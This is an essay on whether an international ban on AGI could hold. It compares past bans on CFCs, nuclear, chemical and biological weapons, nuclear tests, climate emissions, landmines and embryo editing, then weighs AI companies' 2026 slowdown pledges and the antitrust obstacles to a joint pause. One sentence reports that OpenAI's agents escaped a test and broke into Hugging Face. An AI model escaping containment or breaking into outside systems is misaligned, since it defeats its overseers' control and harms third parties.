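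Campaigners against AGI could make the same mistake. Many people would support a ban on superintelligence but not on most AI research. If campaigners insist on both, there may be no treaty. But AI differs from cloning in one respect. Research on cloned embryos doesn't make it much harder to stop people from cloning babies, whereas better training methods would make a ban on AGI steadily harder to enforce.

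Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an embryo so that the resulting person can pass the change on. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly allowed it. But the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had already done so. In November 2018 a journalist found records of his trial, and He then announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child from the trial was born later.

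He Jiankui seems to have expected admiration for creating gene-edited babies. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who had said he would do something similar, didn't go ahead.

The case gives little reason to expect insiders to report violations. Several American scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans, and some had advised him against them, but none went public. Almost everyone in his field thought this was wrong, yet the secret lasted until after the births. An AGI ban that relied on whistleblowers would need to do much more to encourage them to speak up.

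Refraining from creating gene-edited babies has been fairly easy because few people want them. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. No country gains an advantage over another from a handful of edited babies, and any larger benefit would take a generation to appear.

That may be changing. In 2025 several American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they were working towards editing embryos to prevent disease. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would go ahead only if research showed the method was safe. The same year, three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. American law stops the regulator from considering an application for such a trial, so a company that wanted to start soon would have to find a more permissive country, and there would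 be no treaty under which anyone could object.

### What the successes share, and how much of it AGI has

All three treaties began with a few governments that could achieve most of the intended effect themselves. AGI development is at least as concentrated, since nearly all frontier developers are in two countries and a few companies, above all NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, dominate the supply of advanced AI chips. This concentration may not last, however. Scher and colleagues expect the bottlenecks in the supply chain to loosen the longer an agreement is delayed.

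Some treaties also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. The Montreal Protocol cut them off from CFCs, and the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts which chemicals members may sell them. A coalition that controlled AI chips could similarly cut off outsiders. That threat would be easier to enforce than the one that worried South Korea under the Montreal Protocol, because chips are much easier to trace than the CFC solvent once used to clean a circuit board.

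Cheating on these bans usually required something physical that other people could find, though often not quickly. Inspectors could find large data centres, but AGI research leaves little physical evidence. Nuclear inspectors also benefit because a bomb takes about as much plutonium now as it did decades ago, while the number of chips needed for an AI of a given ability keeps falling. Enrichment plants did get smaller and easier to hide as centrifuges improved, which made the NPT harder to enforce. The same problem would develop much faster under an AGI ban unless the ban also held back research.

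These bans differ most from a ban on AGI in what the leading countries gave up. Those countries had substitutes for CFCs, little use for nerve gas and little interest in cloning humans. Nuclear weapons were valuable, and the five leading countries kept theirs. None of these bans required the strongest states to give up something they thought might decide who dominated the world. A ban on AGI would require that of the United States and China, so it would depend far more than the others did on both countries fearing AGI itself.

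Each of these bans also survived at least one violation. If one defector had been enough to defeat them, the NPT would have failed by 1974, the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2017 at the latest, the Montreal Protocol around 2013 and the norm against editing babies in 2018. A supporter of an AGI ban can fairly reply that governments tolerated these violations because they could live with the consequences. No government would risk a war over banned chemicals in insulating foam, but leaders who believed that a secret project might kill everyone would act faster and more forcefully. Yet American presidents did regard a North Korean bomb as a grave danger, had more than a decade's warning, and still judged an attack too risky.

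## Which international bans have failed, and how many defectors did it take?

Great powers did most of the damage to the bans that failed. The Soviet Union's refusal was enough to end the first plan for controlling nuclear weapons, and the Soviets secretly broke the ban on biological weapons from the day it took effect. Small countries could do comparable harm only when a treaty's rules let any one of them block it. The main threat to a ban on AGI may therefore be the great powers that set it up, rather than the number of countries that have to agree.

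### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study this episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. The first detailed American plan came from a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would never be enough, so they wanted a United Nations agency to own all the uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The agency would spread these plants across several countries, so that no country would get them all if the arrangement collapsed.

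Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the official version to the UN that June, made it much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. His version let no country veto the punishment of violators. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so Moscow would have revealed its secrets before Washington gave up any bombs. The United States could then have changed its mind and lost very little. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that every country destroy its bombs within three months, which meant the Americans would disarm first, and that each country punish violators under its own laws.

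In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post from 2026, says negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

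Only two of the twelve parties negotiating the Baruch Plan, the United States and the Soviet Union, were essential, and they couldn't agree. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because the two governments distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Better terms might not have saved the plan. The veto, which Baruch fought hardest over, probably didn't matter much, because the only real sanction against either superpower was the threat of war. The vetoes in the MIRI draft treaty probably don't matter much either, since no vote could force the United States or China to stop.

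The order of the steps mattered more, and a ban on AGI has an advantage there. AGI doesn't exist yet, so nobody would have to dismantle it, and both sides could stop their largest training runs on the same day. Inspections would still be difficult. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its companies' model weights, much as Stalin's government would not open its uranium mines.

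American overconfidence may also have played a part, since a country that expects to stay ahead for a long time has little reason to give up its lead in a treaty. In 1944 two of the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one, yet it surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

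The Soviet Union could start late in the nuclear race and still be secure because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can strike back after any attack. They see no obvious point at which more powerful AI would stop adding to a country's strength. If they are right, a country that lost the race to AGI after a ban failed could have no way to recover.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

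The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has nearly 190 members but no inspectors. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and Britain then drafted a treaty. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how the Americans and Soviets removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft.

At the end of 1971, as the treaty neared completion, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of them run by a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Seven or eight standby factories could together have started making thousands of tonnes of germ weapons within a year of being ordered to.

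The Soviet Union had no obvious need for biological weapons. It already had nuclear ones, and its planes could have delivered germs to no part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China. The documents behind the decision are still secret, but Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, thinks Soviet biologists were part of the reason. They had fallen behind the West and could get money for genetic engineering by promising the army new weapons. A government may break a ban because a few of its scientists and officials benefit, even when the country gains little. The developers an AGI ban would put out of work are much richer and more influential than Soviet biologists were.

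The lack of inspections also meant that an honest party couldn't prove its innocence. American agencies had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information through a double agent, who claimed after 1969 that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Officials ended the deception in mid-1971. Leitenberg doubts that it influenced the Soviet decision, but a government that believed the agent would have had no way to check the claim. Soviet spies never found an American programme because none existed, but they could also have found nothing if one had been well hidden.

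In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Americans couldn't prove otherwise. Conclusive evidence that the Soviets were violating the Biological Weapons Convention came only in October 1989, more than 14 years after it took effect, when the director of a Soviet bioweapons laboratory defected to Britain.

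Detecting the programme didn't end it quickly. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992 and promised to close it, but left the same military officials in charge. Russia agreed that year to let foreigners visit its military laboratories, but it stalled the talks on how to arrange the visits, and the talks ended in 1996. In 2014 three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders. At this speed, a secret AGI project that needed 18 months would have finished long before anyone found it, let alone stopped it.

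The Soviet Union had helped write the convention, yet its cheating alone defeated the convention's main purpose for at least 17 years. The convention survived because other countries didn't rush to copy the Soviet Union, and few of them knew it was cheating. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) still credits the convention with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons that many people had feared.

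Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been trying to add inspections for decades. Negotiations on a binding system collapsed in 2001. The present working group decides by consensus, so any country can hold it up, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. By late August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text of a draft report, with one remaining week of meetings scheduled for December. But on verification, the draft would mainly set up another working group. If countries adopted an AGI ban without inspections, they might never manage to add them later.

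### The ban on nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force, although Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country recently ratified it. It can take effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these are the countries that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

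The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan haven't signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. Some of the other holdouts are also waiting for the United States to ratify.

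The drafters made success very unlikely by giving so many countries a veto. Even if each of the 44 independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only about 10 per cent. The ozone treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem because neither required ratification by a long list of named countries.

Nearly all nuclear testing has stopped. Countries conducted more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996, and fewer than a dozen since. The exceptions were India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea between 2006 and 2017 (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). These three had the most to learn from a test. The United States had already conducted more than 1,000 and could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, so it gave up much less by stopping.

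Cheating is also hard to hide. The treaty's organisation runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which measure shock waves from explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six North Korean tests within minutes, but neither detection nor the sanctions that followed prevented the next test.

Without a treaty in force, the countries that stopped nuclear testing can resume at any time. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to do so. President Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which they deny. Monitoring stations can miss very small explosions, and the on-site inspections that might settle the matter can't begin until the treaty takes effect. So nine holdouts have prevented the inspections that would make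 the halt more secure, though they haven't caused testing to resume.

### Kyoto and Paris

Free riding did more harm to the climate agreements than secret cheating did. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries but not for China, India or other developing countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

That refusal gave Russia a veto. Kyoto could take effect only once its industrialised members accounted for at least 55 per cent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36 per cent of these emissions and Russia 17 per cent, so the other countries could reach only 47 per cent without them. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Counting emissions instead of countries keeps small holdouts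 from blocking a treaty, but each large country that refuses gives the remaining large ones more power to block it.

The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target was having to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. Canada was emitting far more than its target allowed and left the treaty, which its government said would save about C$14 billion. Japan and Russia stayed but refused to accept new targets.

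Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015 because it let each choose its own target and imposed no penalty for missing it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. No other country left after the first US withdrawal, since the remaining members still benefited from one another's cuts. *Lessons for COP30*, an article from Earth.Org, calls the climate treaties weak and ineffective. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990, though they might have risen further without the agreements.

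A ban on AGI couldn't let each country set its own limit, as the Paris Agreement does, because a country that chose a generous limit could build the AGI that everyone else had given up. Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol is a more useful precedent because it shows why penalties need to reach countries that leave. The MIRI draft tries to ensure this by making countries give up their large computing clusters before they leave.

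### The landmine convention

Five European countries have left the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines because they fear Russia, which never joined it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, followed by Finland and Poland early in 2026. Mines are a cheap way to slow an invading army, and Russia has used them on a huge scale in Ukraine.

Until then the convention had done well without the countries that mattered most militarily, Russia, China, India and the United States. More than 160 countries joined and destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. A peaceful country lost little by giving up mines, even if Russia kept them, but after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia's neighbours thought they might lose a great deal by going without them.

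None of the five had to cheat, because a member may leave with six months' notice, and the others could do little except criticise. The drafters foresaw that countries would be most tempted to leave during a war, so a country that is fighting when the six months end has to stay in until the fighting stops. In 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension.

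One powerful holdout thus set off five withdrawals and a suspension, almost three decades after the signing. It had stayed out from the start, but it had come to look more threatening. An AGI ban could unravel in the same way if a country outside it suddenly seemed close to building AGI. Its neighbours might restart their own projects even if they still thought AGI was dangerous.

### Do treaties usually work?

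Famous cases might be misleading, so it helps to look at treaties in general. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first attempt to combine the statistical research on whether treaties achieve their aims. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases and found 224 evaluations among 24,096 records. Only 82 gave enough detail to pool, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

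Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. The pooled results for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security showed no significant benefit. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

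Treaties negotiated in large forums also tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because the drafters weakened them until everyone could agree. In an interview with Nautilus, Poirier said the better results came from treaties with "less than five countries or so". This finding and the one on enforcement both favour a ban that the United States and China negotiate first and enforce with real penalties. The study's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, already included the comparisons by enforcement and number of countries, so the researchers didn't choose them after seeing the results.

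Cause and effect are hard to separate in the study because countries choose which treaties to join. The study linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, but Poirier and Hoffman themselves suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties to look good. Similarly, governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey. If so, adding penalties to an unpopular treaty would help less than the correlation suggests.

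The data can also understate progress. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) argues that human rights monitors have become stricter over time, so a country that treats people better may still get the same rating or a worse one. After correcting for this, the paper finds that countries that ratify human rights treaties do respect those rights more.

A third difficulty is that the study compares outcomes as different as child labour and trade by converting them all into Z-statistics, which measure how far a result stands out from chance. A tiny effect in a huge sample can have a higher Z-statistic than a large effect in a small one. The pooled figures are therefore better evidence of whether a kind of treaty has an effect than of how large that effect is. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that "no significant benefit" can also mean that too few good studies exist.

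An average over 53 treaties is weak evidence about one with unusual features. The ozone treaty, for example, is an environmental treaty that eliminated about 98 per cent of the chemicals it covers. The study is most useful as a warning against a ban that relies on inspections and publicity without penalties.

### All the cases together

| Ban | Parties | Essential parties | Defector's gain | Detection | Response | Defectors and result |
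|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 198 | Four big users, then China and India | Slightly cheaper foam | About five years | Closures, fines | Many companies; held |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | About 190 | The superpowers and every country able to build a bomb | Protection from attack | Often late | Sanctions, bombing or acceptance | Four new nuclear states since 1968; mostly held |
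| Chemical weapons | 193 | United States, Russia | A weapon against unprotected people | Fast | Air strikes, loss of vote | Syria; mostly held |
| Cloning people, editing embryos | No treaty | Every country with suitable clinics | Fame | After the births | Prison | One scientist; held |
| Baruch Plan | 12 negotiating | United States, Soviet Union | The bomb | Open refusal | Arms race | One refusal; never began |
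| Biological weapons | Nearly 190 | United States, Soviet Union | A weapon against Europe and China | 14 years | Diplomatic pressure | One founder; failed to stop it |
| Nuclear tests | 179 ratified | 44 by its rules, about nine in practice | A proven weapon | Minutes | Sanctions | Nine holdouts, three of which tested; not in force |
| Greenhouse gases (Paris) | About 195 | The largest emitters | Cheaper energy | Open | Almost none | Many; emissions rose |
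| Landmines | About 160 | None until Russia became a threat | Cheap border defence | Open | Criticism | Five left; weakened |
| AGI | None yet | United States, China, other able builders, key chip suppliers | Possibly a decisive advantage | Likely for 100,000 chips, doubtful for 1,000 | Trade limits, sanctions, force | Perhaps one would be enough |

The worst failures were bans on weapons that a great power thought it might need against another. What a defector stands to gain is therefore a better guide to whether a ban will hold than the number of parties. The ozone treaty has the most members with binding limits and is the clearest success, while the Baruch Plan failed with only one of the two signatures it needed. Judged by the defector's gain, a ban on AGI would be among the most likely to fail, unless governments come to believe that building AGI would destroy them too.

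Nine cases are far too few to give a reliable success rate. If the first four count as successes and the other five as failures, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 14 to 79 per cent. That range assumes a random sample, but the table includes these cases partly because they are famous. Adding little-noticed bans that nobody has much wanted to break, such as the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, would raise the rate, while adding bans that governments never drafted would lower it. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, the table counts one treaty as a failure even though testing nearly stopped under it.

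None of these bans forbade anything as commercially valuable as AGI could be, either. Even the lower estimate of what AI could be worth worldwide each year is about 200 times the inflation-adjusted value of all American goods and services that involved CFCs in 1987.

The Baruch Plan is probably the closest precedent, because in 1946 people expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity and new medicines, and the technology was still developing fast. It also shows how easily drafters can misjudge such a technology. Oppenheimer's group proposed to supply national power plants with "denatured" uranium and plutonium, which experts of the time wrongly believed couldn't be used in bombs. If governments had adopted the plan, the treaty would have included a safeguard that didn't work, and fixing it might have required Soviet consent.

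## Can rival companies and their researchers restrain one another?

The leading American AI companies could probably delay AGI by some months if they all stopped together. They couldn't prevent it, because they have no authority over Chinese companies or newcomers, and little over one another. Their researchers are hard to replace for now, so they could slow AGI considerably if many of them refused to work on it, but AI is starting to do their jobs. Companies and staff came closer to agreeing on restraint in 2026 than ever before, so that year is a good test of voluntary agreement.

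### What the companies promised in 2026

| Date | Event | What it committed anyone to do | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic report | Nothing firm, though Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause | Other frontier developers verifiably do the same |
| 28 July | Employees' statement | Nothing | None |
| 12 September | Leaders of four companies endorse a slower pace | Anthropic, then OpenAI, to admit outside evaluators | None |
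| 29 September | White House Accord | Companies to set up safety teams and hire auditors, voluntarily | None |
| 30 November | Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic to start its next big training run at least six weeks late | None |

The June report, *When AI Builds Itself*, came closest to a promise to stop. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic, who wrote it according to Quartz, thought the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. They wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes their conditions: several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, be able to check one another, and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. No such arrangement existed,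 so Anthropic could keep building without contradicting the report.

The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026) describes the tools in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* as something to use if slowing down ever became necessary. The mild wording helped people with different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories, who included Amodei, disagreed with one another. The list had 1,134 names on the first day and later grew to 1,386.

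That summer OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. So a company can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals, at least after a frightening accident.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within nine hours three rivals had endorsed it: Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Berkowitz notes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. None of them specified what pace would be slow enough. Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid, though "slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).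 Nobody outside OpenAI could check this claim, because nobody can observe how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

The only firm commitment that day was to let outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei promised this for Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By November some evaluators were working inside Anthropic. They don't slow anyone down by themselves, but any agreement to stop would need outsiders with this kind of access.

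Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refused to join. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he said it was up to each company to make its own technology safe, and that he expected competition to push companies to do it. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, which sells chips to most of them, has said they should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). Zuckerberg's argument works for harms that customers notice and can blame on one product, but it works badly for loss of control, because most of the people harmed would not be the company's customers, and customers might never get the chance to stop buying from it.

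The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments, not the ban on superintelligence its name suggests. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Meta's participation suggests that companies can agree on auditors much more easily than on how fast to develop AI.

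On 30 November, Amodei announced measures that slow Anthropic's frontier work. The company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. The announcement did not oblige other companies to do the same.

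### What a six-week delay achieves

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic did not delay research. Its staff and existing models can spend the six weeks finding better methods, so the run that starts in January should get more out of the same chips.

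The estimate is therefore not a clean measure of what happens when one company stops everything. A simple formula gives an upper limit for that. If a group of developers stops for a time d, and the best developer outside the group is a time g behind them, the first dangerous system arrives later by at most

min(d, g).

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So if the leading company closed tomorrow, that would delay AGI by a few months at most, and if all the American companies stopped, the delay would be 6 to 12 months. These delays could be somewhat longer because the followers would lose someone to copy, but no voluntary agreement inside the United States is likely to delay AGI by several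 years.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and for Anthropic he may be right. If the company loses close to six weeks of its lead to gain the world 2 or 3 days, it gives up about 17 days for each day gained. A company would have to be unusually public-spirited to keep doing that alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described the same problem in July: many in the industry thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no company felt able to slow down by itself.

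Longer waits before using new models would do more. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly better model to improve future ones. The table shows the estimated effects if companies waited this long throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
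|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The figures for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, which uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two columns are not independent evidence. The delay exceeds 60 days because the waits accumulate, but it is still modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two", whereas a 60-day waiting period would add about a third of a year.

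A company that acts alone can still persuade others, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This seems plausible for outside evaluators, which OpenAI promised to accept within days. But a company would find it much harder to attract ambitious AI researchers by announcing that it had stopped building AI.

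### "We stop if the others do"

Anthropic's June statement was a conditional promise. Such promises make sense when one company stopping alone would achieve little, but companies that all make them can wait indefinitely for one another to stop.

Suppose five companies are building AGI. Company A will stop if at least one other does, B if at least two others do, C if at least three do, and D and E only if all four others do. If all five stop at once, every condition holds and nobody wants to start again. But while all five are building, nobody's condition holds, so nobody stops. They could solve this with a contract that takes effect only when all five have signed, much as a treaty comes into force after enough ratifications.

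A contract doesn't help if one company refuses outright. If E won't stop on any terms, D drops out because it would stop only if all four others did. That leaves C with two companies stopping alongside it instead of the three it requires, so C drops out too, followed by B and A. E's refusal keeps all five building, though four were willing to stop. If each of those four had required one fewer company to join it, A would have been willing to stop alone, B with one other, C with two and D with three, and all four would have stopped despite E.

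Meta was in E's position in September, and so were the Chinese companies. The other companies could ask for less, but past a certain point that would be foolish, because if the company that keeps building is just three months behind, the rest would give up their products to delay AGI by only three months. A government can change this by forbidding E to build.

A promise's credibility also depends on its wording. Anthropic's condition covers developers "at or near the frontier", which could mean four companies or a dozen, so Anthropic could always find one more that hadn't stopped. A more credible promise would specify which companies count, a limit that outsiders can measure, and who judges whether the companies have met it. The company would also face a penalty for breaking its word, perhaps the loss of a large deposit.

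Lifland prefers capping the compute that companies use for AI research over holding back each model until its developer shows that it is safe. Evaluators can count chip-hours, but honest experts may disagree about whether a model is safe.

He also recommends that the United States pause research first, rather than promise to pause if China does. It would then try hard to negotiate a deal, and resume as slowly as it safely could if China seemed determined to race. This offer is easier to believe because the United States would already have given up research time. How long it can wait for an answer depends on its lead. If that lead is 6 to 12 months, a three-month trial would use up between a quarter and a half of it. A company that leads its nearest rival by a month or two could hardly risk such a pause.

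### Competition law and the lawyers' advice

American companies that agreed to stop developing AGI might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A coordinated pause might fall into this category because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing products.

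Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to explain how the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. In the scheme, a company whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it, other companies pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal pact between the companies carries the most legal risk. Duties to notify, inspections and penalties would make companies keep to the pause, but a prosecutor would also want to use them as evidence.

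Arguing that an agreement improves safety might not help companies in court. In a case about professional engineers, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on outsiders. But a company would have to spend years in court to find out, and could face triple damages, class actions and lawsuits from individual states, which can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

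Altman has said OpenAI doesn't need an antitrust exemption before it works on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is true of anything a company does alone, but much less clear for a collective stop, which would matter most. Amodei accepts that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs the government's support.

Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into how competitors may work together. A law requiring developers to stop would solve the problem most cleanly, because obeying a law isn't conspiring with competitors. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private agreement but would barely hinder a treaty that governments put into their own laws.

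### Investors, outsiders and motives

Investors did not punish Anthropic in November for announcing a six-week slowdown, even though investors in AI companies are mostly paying for future models. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, having fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought that six weeks would do the company little harm and make it look responsible. They would react differently to a permanent stop, which would deny them those future models.

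OpenAI chose to avoid that kind of pressure for a while. Altman said in September that it wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This only postpones the problem, since OpenAI's current investors also expect a return.

Chinese developers are a harder obstacle, because no American agreement applies to them. Berkowitz found no sign that anyone in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei says that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. His plan therefore allows American companies to give up part of their lead to work on safety, but not to stop until China does.

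Developers who publish open weights also have reason to object. Nobody can take back published weights, so rules requiring a company to keep control of its model after release would in effect forbid their business. Willison (2026) describes an open letter from the same summer that defended open weights as part of a long tradition of building on one another's technology. Anthropic didn't sign it. The company published its own position instead, warning about misuse but saying that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

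Many people suspect that the leading companies want rules mainly to shut out rivals. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that nobody could sell cheap copies of its drugs. This worry is reasonable for costly tests and licences, which a company with billions in revenue can afford more easily than a start-up. It is less reasonable for a ban that makes everyone stop at the same fixed level, because the leader would give up the most while followers could still catch up to that level. Self-interest can also help a ban succeed. DuPont stood to profit from replacing CFCs, and its support helped bring about the ozone treaty.

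David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged the companies on the night of 12 September. He said they were free to slow down whenever they liked, and that if they waited for the government, their statements would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to make regulation serve the companies it is supposed to control. He was right that they were legally free to do so, since a company that slows down alone risks nothing under the Sherman Act. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic had partly met his challenge, at some disadvantage to itself. But even a sincere company that stops alone delays AGI by no more than its lead over the next one.

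### Could the researchers refuse?

If only a few hundred people in the world can lead a frontier training run, and perhaps a few thousand can improve AI at all, then nearly everyone whose refusal to work on AGI would matter could fit in one meeting hall.

Employees can overrule an AI company's board, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. But they were trying to keep the company going, and they could have worked at Microsoft instead. Employees who refused to build AGI anywhere would give up their salaries and often valuable shares.

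Scientists have also jointly paused research, even though it set back their own work. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks, and as far as anyone knows, everyone did. But the suspension lasted only months, the researchers were mostly academics, and no company was losing billions during it.

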